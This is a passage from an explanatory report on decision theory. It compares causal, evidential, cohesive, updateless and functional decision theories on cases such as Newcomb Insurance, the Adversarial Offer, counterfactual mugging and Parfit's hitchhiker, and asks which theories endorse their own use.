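Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, devised the best known of these cases, which he calls *Newcomb Insurance*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before the agent opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These are her total winnings:

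| | Forecast was one box | Forecast was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable. A sophisticated chooser works out what she will do later and then treats it as given. Once she has taken her boxes, betting "right" is worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75, or $15, and betting "wrong" is worth −$15, so she knows she will bet "right". That leaves the first and third rows. CDT recommends one box if she thinks the forecast was probably one box, and two boxes if she thinks it was probably two. Either way, she could have made $50 more, whatever the forecast was, by taking the fourth row instead of the first or the second instead of the third.

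Causal decision theorists complain that one-boxers in the ordinary Newcomb problem knowingly pass up an extra $1,000. Ahmed answers that CDT leads its own followers to pass up $50 here. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Ahmed acknowledges followers of EDT pass it up too. Ahmed was trying to show that the complaint doesn't favour CDT.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a causal decision theorist, replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her later bet as she would someone else's act. Two people who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the agent choosing a box can't also choose the bet, so it doesn't matter that another combination pays more.

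Schwarz acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The two prisoners want different things, whereas the agent wants the same total at both stages, learns nothing important in between and reasons well throughout. If she made both choices together, then under CDT she should not bet "right", and it seems strange that a short delay should reverse this. Schwarz accepts the difference because, without the delay, the agent would control both choices at once.

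Binding herself doesn't simply solve the agent's problem here. If she expects to carry out the fourth row's plan, she also expects that the predictor forecast two boxes, which makes the second row look better. If she expects to carry out the second, the fourth looks better. Schwarz notes that a plan can be best by CDT's standard only if she believes she won't choose it. If she also has a coin that the predictor can't foresee, she could plan to let the coin choose the boxes and to bet "wrong", which is worth $75. But under the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an agent who takes the decisions one at a time picks one box and bets "right". With a 90% reliable predictor, that is worth 0.9 × $125 − 0.1 × $75, or $105. So being able to settle the whole plan in advance could leave her $30 worse off on average.

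Neal doubts that anyone could stage the case by ordinary means. The bet on "right" is attractive only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, and people whose reasoning keeps reversing may be hard to predict. The organisers could change the payoffs to suit a less accurate predictor, but this would change how people choose, and the accuracy might fall to 50%. Neal thinks a predictor who simulated people's thoughts could be accurate enough, and that CDT, once its shifting advice is resolved, would then recommend the sensible choice. Even if he is right about this case, another case needs a predictor only slightly better than chance.

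### Paying to avoid one's own choice

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes the *Adversarial Offer*, in which a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and the buyer and seller both think her prediction is 75% reliable.

Whichever box the buyer takes, it has a 25% chance of containing the money, so his expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. A buyer who follows CDT treats the contents as already fixed and estimates how likely each box is to be full. The seller fills every box except the one she predicts he will buy, so at least one is full, and before he decides he must give at least one box a 50% chance or better of being full. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3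 − $1, or $0.50, so CDT recommends it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that he has probably made a bad bargain.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and is due to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will otherwise follow CDT on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20, though he could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

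If the buyer makes a mistake, it seems to be on Tuesday. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20. A causal theorist cannot give her usual explanation, that an early commitment influences the forecast, because the forecast is already a day old on Monday. Nothing between Monday and Tuesday changes what the buyer can influence, but CDT treats a choice differently when it becomes the present one.

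Suppose the buyer could bind himself on Monday at no cost. He would no longer pay the $0.20, but he would bind himself to buy the box that, by CDT's calculation, is already worth at least $0.50 more than it costs. He would then lose $0.25 on average. The Binding Principle therefore excuses the certain loss but not the expected loss that led to it. He would have kept his money only if he had bound himself before Sunday's forecast.

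Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, blames losses like this on the idea that an agent has a special perspective on the act she is considering. An agent who follows CDT ignores what an act indicates about things it doesn't cause when deciding whether to do it, but once she has acted, that evidence is relevant to her next decision. *Frustration and Delay* describes an agent who may take one of two boxes now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. One box contains a million dollars, and a brain scan has already shown which she will end up taking. If she follows CDT, she declines the $1,000 and finishes $1,000 poorer, with no benefit in return.

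The seller doesn't need to be very accurate, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict a causal decision theorist well enough. Suppose the seller is right 55% of the time about which box the buyer will take and puts $2.10 in the other one. If the buyer thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box, each looks worth $1.05, so he pays his dollar, although he can expect only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against human players.

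Tossing a coin does not fully protect the buyer either. CDT permits him to toss one when the boxes look equally good, but never requires it. And if the seller could see that the buyer was about to toss a coin and would empty both boxes as a penalty, CDT would tell the buyer not to toss it.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz questions whether CDT recommends buying at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer use the credences he had before he deliberated. Schwarz holds that an option must still look best at the time of choice. Neither box meets this condition, because settling on a box gives the buyer reason to think it is empty. Buying nothing fails too, because a buyer who has settled on buying nothing should expect both boxes to be full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average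 and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can, no choice is stable, and Schwarz suggests that perhaps none is permitted or forbidden.

This reply protects CDT from the charge that it permits a sure loss, but it leaves a predictable buyer without advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a revision that does give advice. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which each box is probably empty, and judge every option by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then buy nothing and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

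Schwarz finds a case from Gallow harder to deal with. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle, with A following C. A reliable predictor has already predicted both decisions and put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent has taken A. If she is about to keep it, A is empty and B contains $100. If she is about to swap, A contains a debt of $100 and B is empty. B is better by $100 in both cases, so CDT recommends paying the $60 to swap, and an agent who does so almost certainly loses $60. A follower of EDT keeps her first box and breaks even.

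Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to people in a tragedy of the commons, who each act rationally but together ruin a shared resource. Schwarz objects that no such tragedy can arise among agents who all care only about the same total. The swapping agent makes only two decisions, unlike the apparent counterexample of Eve's advisors, which involves infinitely many advisors. Schwarz thinks the set-up favours followers of EDT, much as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor gives them better boxes. Binding would also help the agent. If she could choose a complete plan while she thought all three final boxes equally likely, she would value any plan without a swap at $0 and any plan with a swap at −$60.

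### Sophisticated and resolute choice

The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday is a sophisticated chooser, because he takes precautions against what he will do on Tuesday. Eve can be sophisticated too, but it doesn't help her, because she does better to take the present piece no matter how many she expects to take later.

A resolute Eve, the kind McClennen preferred, decides to take 100 pieces and refuses the rest because that was her plan. Meacham notes that McClennen's view, and similar ones from David Gauthier and Michael Bratman, oblige her to stop if she has planned to. Meacham's own cohesive theory only permits her to stop, but she needs neither a plan nor willpower to do so.

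Arntzenius and colleagues would say that the resolute Eve ignores a compelling reason to take piece 101. They still think intentions can be useful. Their example is Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he never has a reason to prefer one answer to the other. If he can form an intention at the start to keep saying "1", and that would make him likely to do it, he is irrational not to form it. An ordinary intention is enough for Fred because he never has a reason to break it, whereas every new piece of apple gives Eve a reason to break hers.

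McClennen's proposal gives up a principle called *separability*, which requires an agent's choice to depend only on the options and outcomes still ahead of her. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a resolute version of CDT, *policy-CDT*, in which an agent follows the plan to which CDT would have committed her before the first decision. The buyer then refuses to pay on Monday, since declining both offers is certain to be $0.20 better than paying. But if he uses CDT to choose his plan on Monday, he will plan to buy a box. His expected loss is then $0.25, which is $0.05 more than the sophisticated buyer paid. Being resolute helps him only if he made his plan before the seller made her forecast.

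The result can depend on trivial details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's boxes. Under policy-CDT, she takes one box, because on Thursday she could still influence the prediction. If we remove the peppermint, her first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, and she takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer think a causal decision theorist may find this unacceptable.

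They also imagine that the buyer's wife receives the Monday offer. The couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays $0.20 to keep him away from the boxes. It is unclear what policy-CDT recommends for either of them, since neither makes both decisions.

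## How do updateless and functional theories try to pass the test?

Under policy-CDT, what an agent should do on Saturday can depend on whether she had to decide about a peppermint on Thursday. Meacham's cohesive theory avoids this by ranking policies from the same standpoint throughout an agent's life. Several other theories do the same, and most of them also treat a choice as the output of a computation that copies of the agent and predictors may also be running. These two changes to CDT solve different problems, and a theory can make either one without the other.

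### Acting as if already bound

Meacham defines the *cohesive expected utility* of a policy *s* as

$$CoEU(s) = \sum_{w} ic(w : s)\cdot iu(w)$$

where *ic* stands for the agent's initial credences and *iu* for her initial utilities. The theory has an evidential and a causal version, depending on whether the weight *ic(w : s)* is a conditional or an imaged probability. The agent finds a policy with the highest score, looks up the situation she is in now, and performs the act that the policy assigns to it.

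She still uses what she learns. A situation includes her current credences, so the woman with the umbrella carries it when rain is forecast. Her evidence determines which part of the policy applies, but it doesn't change how she ranks policies. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent gives up nothing by choosing this way, because one of the policies open to her is to act exactly as an agent who updates on every observation would. The updating agent, however, can't always do what the best policy requires.

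Much depends on what "initial credences" means. Meacham prefers the credences the agent ought to have if she had no evidence at all, which he calls her "ur-priors". He thinks it would be arbitrary to favour the first credences she ever had over, say, her last ones. Dennis Whitcomb suggested to Meacham a reading similar to ur-priors, on which they are the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

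The choice between first credences and ur-priors matters in the extreme transparent-box problem, where the agent has known what is in both boxes for as long as she has had beliefs. The evidential version recommends taking both boxes if it uses her first credences, because they already include the contents of box B. It recommends taking one if it uses ur-priors, which include no such information.

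An agent may also not know what her initial credences were. Meacham's second formula averages over the possibilities:

$$CoEU_2(s) = \sum_{i} cr(ic_i)\sum_{w} ic_i(w : s)\cdot u(w)$$

Here *cr(ic_i)* is her present credence that *ic_i* was her starting point, and *u* gives her present utilities. Like CDT and EDT, this version depends only on her current credences, utilities and options. Meacham's definition of self-recommendation assumes a theory of that kind, so it applies to the second formula but not strictly to the first.

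Several people asked Meacham why it would be reasonable for an agent to act on credences she no longer has. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the complaint assumes that his theory is wrong. If it means doing what cohesive theory recommends, the agent is already reasonable. He thinks we should judge the theory by its recommendations, and he admits that some of them are odd. For example, it tells an alcoholic to go to the bar, because "go, and don't drink" is her best policy, even though she will probably drink once there.

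### Paying after losing the toss

*Counterfactual mugging* is a harder case for the idea of a fixed standpoint. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he has explained the setup and asked for the $100.

CDT recommends refusing, because paying would have no good effects. So does EDT, because she already knows that the coin landed tails and paying can't be evidence that she will get the prize. Before the toss, however, the two policies have these values:

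$$EU(\text{pay on tails}) = 0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950, \qquad EU(\text{refuse}) = 0$$

If she had known about the arrangement before the prediction and the toss, either theory would have recommended that she give up any amount under $4,950 to bind herself to pay. Cohesive theory recommends that she pay now if her initial credences in heads and tails were equal. With these stakes, paying is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

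A one-boxer who sees a full transparent box gives up $1,000 but still leaves with a million. The agent who pays the mugger gets nothing for her $100, and she knows this when she pays. Paying is a good policy only because of what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it landed tails. A critic who finds this unacceptable can object to every theory that ranks policies from the standpoint before the toss, whichever version of "initial credences" it uses.

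### The driver in the desert

The same reasoning seems more attractive in *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

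Once she is in the city, CDT recommends keeping the money because paying gains her nothing, and EDT recommends keeping it because paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer. An agent who knows she will follow either theory can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind. Judged from the desert, the policies have these values:

$$EU(\text{pay}) = -(0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990$$

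$$EU(\text{keep the money}) = -0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = -990{,}000$$

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to taking one box when both boxes are transparent and full. Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff in the desert problem gives the payoffs of the transparent-box problem. Arriving and paying becomes $1,000,000, arriving and not paying becomes $1,001,000, and being left behind becomes $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people are responding to how the stories are told, since one involves a death in the desert and the betrayal of a rescuer, and the other involves money left in a box. The equivalence shows that the two intuitions can't both be right, but a causal theorist could still take both boxes and be consistent by saying that the hitchhiker has a moral duty to pay but no self-interested reason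 to.

The equivalence is exact only if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *if she saw that box B was full*. A predictor who forecasts simply whether she will take one box would always be wrong about a contrary agent, who takes one box if B is empty and both if it is full. Meacham excludes such agents from the game. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, propose instead that an accurate prediction should always depend on an agent's rule for deciding and never directly on the decision. The contrary agent's rule is to take both boxes when she sees the money, so the predictor can forecast that correctly and leave B empty.

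Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes, since she knows that seeing the money will lead her to take both boxes. An agent who chooses policies from a fixed standpoint has no reason to avoid looking, because the information can't change which policy she prefers and she can always adopt a policy that ignores it.

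### One choice in several places

A fixed standpoint doesn't help with a forecast the agent could never have influenced. If Newcomb's predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the causal version of cohesive theory still recommends taking both boxes, because the agent would never have bound herself to take only one.

Soares and Fallenstein find the same limitation in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher makes her prediction from the agent's original code. A version of CDT that chooses policies refuses to pay in the simpler case, where the threat depends on a policy the agent can still influence. In Retro Blackmail it still pays, because no policy it adopts after it starts running has any causal effect on the researcher's prediction. A follower of CDT rejects the patch for the same reason.

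To avoid this result, Soares and Fallenstein change what the agent imagines when it compares its options. Under CDT, it imagines acting differently while the researcher's calculation stays the same. But the agent and the calculation run the same algorithm on the same problem, so they can't give different answers. The agent should instead imagine the algorithm giving a different answer. It then refuses to pay. If the algorithm's answer is "pay", the researcher foresees payment and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million. If the answer is "refuse", she foresees that she would get no money and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

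Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336, we can be fairly confident that the other does too. In their terms, the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators are pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

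This distinction separates predictors from the gene that makes people chew gum. A predictor works out what the agent's way of deciding will produce, so her forecast would have been different if that way of deciding produced something else. Whether someone has the gene doesn't depend on any such calculation. An agent who reasons like this takes one box and also chews gum, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought inconsistent.

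This change can't replace the fixed standpoint. An agent who has seen a full transparent box and treats its contents as settled gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, however many copies of her computation there are. To take only one box, she has to reason that if she took both, she would have seen something different.

### Timeless, updateless and functional theories

Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the chewing gum problem, where the option that is better whatever the facts seems clearly right. Yudkowsky began his answer by noting that a follower of CDT would bind herself to one-box but would not bind herself to avoid gum. He wanted a theory that recommended one-boxing and chewing gum directly, so that its followers would not need to bind themselves or wish for another theory.

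The result was *timeless decision theory*, which keeps CDT's causal diagrams but adds variables for the results of abstract computations and represents the agent's decision as one of them. Yudkowsky expected followers of CDT to switch to it, but a follower who can choose any rule prefers Son of CDT.

Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* of 2009 came from his thought experiment about a program choosing its own source code. The theory nearly turns the test of reflective stability into a decision procedure, since the program does now whatever it would have written itself to do. Soares and Fallenstein identify two ideas behind the theory. First, the agent chooses a whole policy before taking account of what it has observed, as David Gauthier had recommended in 1994. Second, it treats that policy as the output of an algorithm, an idea they say Yudkowsky and Wolfgang Spohn each discovered independently.

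*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, also has both features, but they present it as a close relative of CDT. Let *P* be the agent's beliefs, *G* a graph of what depends on what, *x* her observations and *V* the value of the outcome. The operator *do* sets a variable to a chosen value and changes only what depends on it. The two theories then recommend

$$CDT(P,G,x) = \arg\max_{a}\; E\big(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\, \text{Obs}=x\big)$$

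$$FDT(P,G,x) = \arg\max_{a}\; E\big(V \mid do(FDT(P,G,x)=a)\big)$$

where "arg max" means the act *a* that makes the expression largest. CDT sets the value of a physical act, whereas FDT sets the output of the function the agent is computing. The second formula also drops the condition "Obs = *x*". The agent's observations determine *which* output she sets, namely her answer to *x*, but she doesn't assume that she would have observed *x* whatever her answer was. The function appears in its own definition, which is harmless, because a program can contain an accurate description of itself without knowing its own output in advance.

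Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formula to a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens to publish something that would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends a letter only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that an agent who would refuse will pay. Always paying costs $1,000, and always refusing costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900. An agent who follows FDT therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer

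has made a mistake. The agent would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

FDT's formula selects a single act, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that selects a complete policy, as updateless theory does. They think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. They also hoped FDT would meet their demand that a correct theory endorse its own use, since its followers act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act, without having to bind themselves.

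### One-boxing without leaving CDT

Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theorists can take one box without adopting a new theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976 but came to see the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality as "self-pitying".

His argument is clearest in the *toxin puzzle*, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the prize doesn't depend on whether she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't intend to.

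Spohn thinks the usual diagrams of such cases show the act and the scan but leave out the *decision*, by which he means the whole state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the result of the scan and the drinking at noon. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few bad hours, and deciding not to drink brings neither, so deciding to drink is better by CDT's own standard.

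In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision likewise causes both the forecast and her taking one box. If we leave the decision out of Spohn's diagram, an arrow runs from the act to the forecast. This arrow stands only for their common cause, so nothing is caused backwards in time. Eells had drawn a similar diagram, but in his an unknown earlier factor causes the forecast and the decision separately. The decision therefore has no effect on the forecast, and two-boxing is right. Spohn makes the same distinction about smoking. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, she should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

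This depends on when the agent decides. In the usual story, she starts deliberating in front of the boxes, after the forecast. Spohn suggests that she may then discover she was committed to one-boxing all along, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though he doesn't think it affects the toxin puzzle. But in the toxin puzzle, too, he counts refusing to reconsider as part of being decided. If the agent did reconsider at noon, under CDT she should not drink. Spohn's agent therefore resembles McClennen's resolute chooser, and a critic of resolute choice could object to both.

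His solution also seems narrower than FDT's. In his diagrams, the decision is an event in the agent's mind that affects the predictor through ordinary causation. Such an event can influence someone who observes the agent after she decides, but not a researcher who has only an older copy of her code.

### Two axes, six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify the theories by how they weigh outcomes and whether they take the agent's observations as given. On the first axis, a theory is evidential, causal or functional, where "functional" means that it uses a logical notion of causation. On the second, it is *updateful* if it evaluates an act given what the agent has observed, and *updateless* if it evaluates her rule for deciding without assuming those observations. These are the recommendations of the six combinations:

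| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The twin runs the same source code as the agent. On the physical notion of causation, changing the agent's rule changes only what her own machine produces from that code. On the logical notion, it changes what the code produces wherever it runs, so the twin's rule changes too. Updateless CDT uses the physical notion, so it defects, just as it pays the retro blackmailer.

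Updateless CDT takes one box in the table because MacDermott and colleagues assume that changing the agent's rule would change the forecast. They equate this theory with policy-CDT, so the entry holds only if the agent's rule comes before the forecast and influences it, as the peppermint case shows.

Meacham's cohesive theory belongs with updateless EDT or updateless CDT, depending on the version. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's proposal and updateful FDT. They find Dai's theory harder to place because neither it nor FDT has been fully formalized. Dai intended the theory to be evidential, but it seems to differ from updateless EDT in cases like the chewing gum problem, so MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT.

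### What if a program gave an answer it doesn't give?

To apply FDT, an agent has to work out what would happen if her decision function gave an answer that it doesn't give. If the function returns "refuse" for a certain input, it is logically necessary that it does, so supposing that it returns "pay" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Statements about what would follow from such impossible suppositions are called *logical counterfactuals*. Yudkowsky and Soares had no satisfactory account of them when they presented FDT, and they call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT.

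Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless regard the problem of reasoning from impossible suppositions as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. A follower of CDT whose brain is deterministic also has to imagine taking actions she can't actually take. These examples are a fair reply to the claim that impossible suppositions are useless for making decisions, but they don't show what an agent should conclude from one.

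An agent can ask without contradiction what would happen if she used a different decision function, but this doesn't avoid the original difficulty. Newcomb's predictor modelled the function she actually uses, so to get the right answer she would have to imagine that the predictor's model of her actual function also behaved like the other one.

Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways of making the idea precise. One is to draw a graph that shows logical as well as causal links. To draw it, the agent must recognise her own algorithm even where someone has disguised it or rewritten it in another programming language. She must also include looser links, such as those to an opponent who copies her choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, or to one who relies on an imperfect model of her. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general method for finding such links.

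The other approach replaces the graph with a search for mathematical proofs. The procedure takes a description of the environment and of the agent's algorithm, and lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the policies and looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that adopting the policy would lead to that outcome. It selects the first policy for which it finds a proof.

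In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150, in millions of dollars. The procedure starts with 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher's model would also refuse, so it selects refusing. The proof covers every copy of the algorithm without anyone having to identify them beforehand.

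However, the search can select the wrong policy, because an "if … then" statement counts as true in logic whenever its first part is false. Suppose "high" earns 3, "medium" earns 2 and "low" earns 1, and a program always outputs "low". We can prove that the program never outputs "medium", so we can also prove that *if* it outputs "medium", it earns 3. A search that tries "medium" before "high" will therefore select "medium" as the best policy.

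The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choice. If it found a proof that it would not select some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, so it would select the policy and contradict the proof. As long as Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. But the procedure needs a computer that can tell whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible to build. It also fails when chance or other agents' reasoning prevents it from proving which outcome a policy leads to. Soares and Fallenstein consider replacing proofs with probabilities conditional on the algorithm's output. This brings back one of EDT's problems, because an output the algorithm certainly won't give has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined.

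MacDermott and colleagues add that it is unclear how an agent could learn the logical links from experience. An agent using EDT can watch similar agents and record their acts and how well they turned out. An agent using CDT can run an experiment that randomly assigns acts to such agents, and one using updateless CDT can randomly assign decision rules instead. But in 2023 they could not describe an experiment, even in principle, that would show what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output everywhere.

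They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking case. An agent who wants to endorse her own way of deciding may therefore be able to do without logical counterfactuals, provided she is uncertain enough about her own decision rule to treat each alternative as possible.

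## Can any theory endorse itself in every situation?

FDT was meant to be a theory that its followers would never wish to replace. No theory that judges actions by their consequences can achieve this in every situation. Take any such theory T, and suppose an inspector will examine agents at noon tomorrow and fine everyone who runs T $1,000. A follower of T who learns this today can avoid the fine by switching to a rule that matches T except that it picks sandwiches in alphabetical order. Switching costs her $10, including the worse lunches, while keeping T costs $1,000, so T recommends switching.

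Switching is better however T weighs outcomes. CDT recommends it because it prevents the fine, EDT because it is evidence that the agent will avoid the fine, and FDT because an agent whose decision function returns "switch" will no longer be running T by noon. If the inspector comes only with probability *q*, switching is still better whenever 1,000*q* > 10, or *q* is above 1%.

T could recommend that its follower keep using T only if it ignored the fine or if the follower valued using T for its own sake at more than $990. A theory that always recommended its own continued use would pass the test in every situation, but never recommending a change would be a defect. Yudkowsky says he would think poorly of any decision algorithm that would not change when a superintelligence threatened to wipe out its user's species.

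So the test needs a restricted class of problems. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, gives a reason for leaving out the inspector. If someone poisoned only the patients who received a flu treatment, those patients would do worse than patients on a placebo, but we would learn nothing about the treatment. Likewise, if a demon kills followers of CDT, their deaths are not evidence against CDT.

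### Rewarding a procedure or rewarding a choice

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", on which an agent takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Agents who follow it choose badly in most situations, but they do best if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the people who use it. A causal theorist such as Schwarz, who thinks one-boxers choose irrationally but end up richer, could say that Newcomb's predictor favours them in the same way.

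Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabetical predictor responds to how an agent reaches her choice, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to a forecast of the choice itself. Yudkowsky had earlier described a predictor who punishes followers of some theory Q. At 7 a.m. the predictor leaves box B empty if the agent follows Q, and otherwise puts a million dollars in it. Nobody has a reason to leave the other $1,000 behind, so everyone takes both boxes. Followers of Q get $1,000 and everyone else gets $1,001,000, and Q's followers could not have got the million by choosing different boxes. In Newcomb's problem, anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, even if she does so because "one" comes before "two" alphabetically.

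Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an agent may not control which procedure she runs, but does control what she chooses. This is hard to reconcile with a test based on which procedure she would choose. The follower of T could pay $10 to escape her fine. Greene's reason for the restriction, that the fine is not evidence of how well T chooses, is better because it holds whether or not she can escape.

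A payoff can also depend on a choice in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both of Newcomb's boxes. They exclude this case because they call a problem fair only if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. But it isn't always obvious where one problem ends. Suppose an agent knows that she will meet both Newcomb's predictor and the mind reader, and that neither makes mistakes. One-boxing brings $1,000,000 in total and two-boxing brings $1,001,000. If we treat the two encounters as a single problem, it is fair, and FDT recommends two-boxing.

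### What the payoffs may depend on

Yudkowsky's more exact definition uses a problem's mechanism, which is the rule that determines what each agent receives. A problem is *decision-determined* if its mechanism depends on nothing about an agent except what she chooses in decisions she definitely faces at some point. The mechanism may include chance, so a predictor who is right 90% of the time is allowed.

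A record of past results can't show that a problem meets this condition. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. But B causes a month's illness only in people with one gene. It would make people with another gene ill for a day, and by coincidence none of them has taken it. Someone who knows she has the second gene should take B. The length of the illness depends on genes too, although the record makes it look as if only the choice of vaccine matters.

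Yudkowsky also defines a narrower class of *action-determined* problems, in which the mechanism refers only to acts the agent has already performed. Newcomb's problem is not in this class, since the predictor fills the box before the agent acts.

A fair problem, as this report uses the term, can depend on what an agent does *or would do*. This is wider than Yudkowsky's class of decision-determined problems, because a forecast may prevent the agent from ever facing the choice it concerns. In counterfactual mugging, the prize on heads depends on how the agent would have answered a request she never receives. A hitchhiker whom the driver leaves in the desert never decides whether to pay. Neither problem is strictly decision-determined under Yudkowsky's definition.

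| Problem | Action-determined | Decision-determined | Depends only on what she does or would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with a penalty for tossing a coin | No | No | No |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, with a perfect driver | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | No | No | Yes |
| The fine for running T | No | No | No |

The second row is Nozick's original version. In a footnote, he specified that the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent whose coin selects box B therefore does worse than one who selects it by reasoning. Yudkowsky removes this penalty by assuming that the predictor can also forecast coin tosses. Newcomb's problem is acceptable by Greene's test because its conditions for reward don't essentially refer to the agent's decision theory.

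### A class on which CDT endorses itself

A causal theorist can propose that only action-determined problems are fair. Yudkowsky agrees that CDT is reflectively consistent on these problems, and that its followers never pay to commit in advance or to avoid information. He also grants that there is something just about holding an agent responsible only for what she has actually done.

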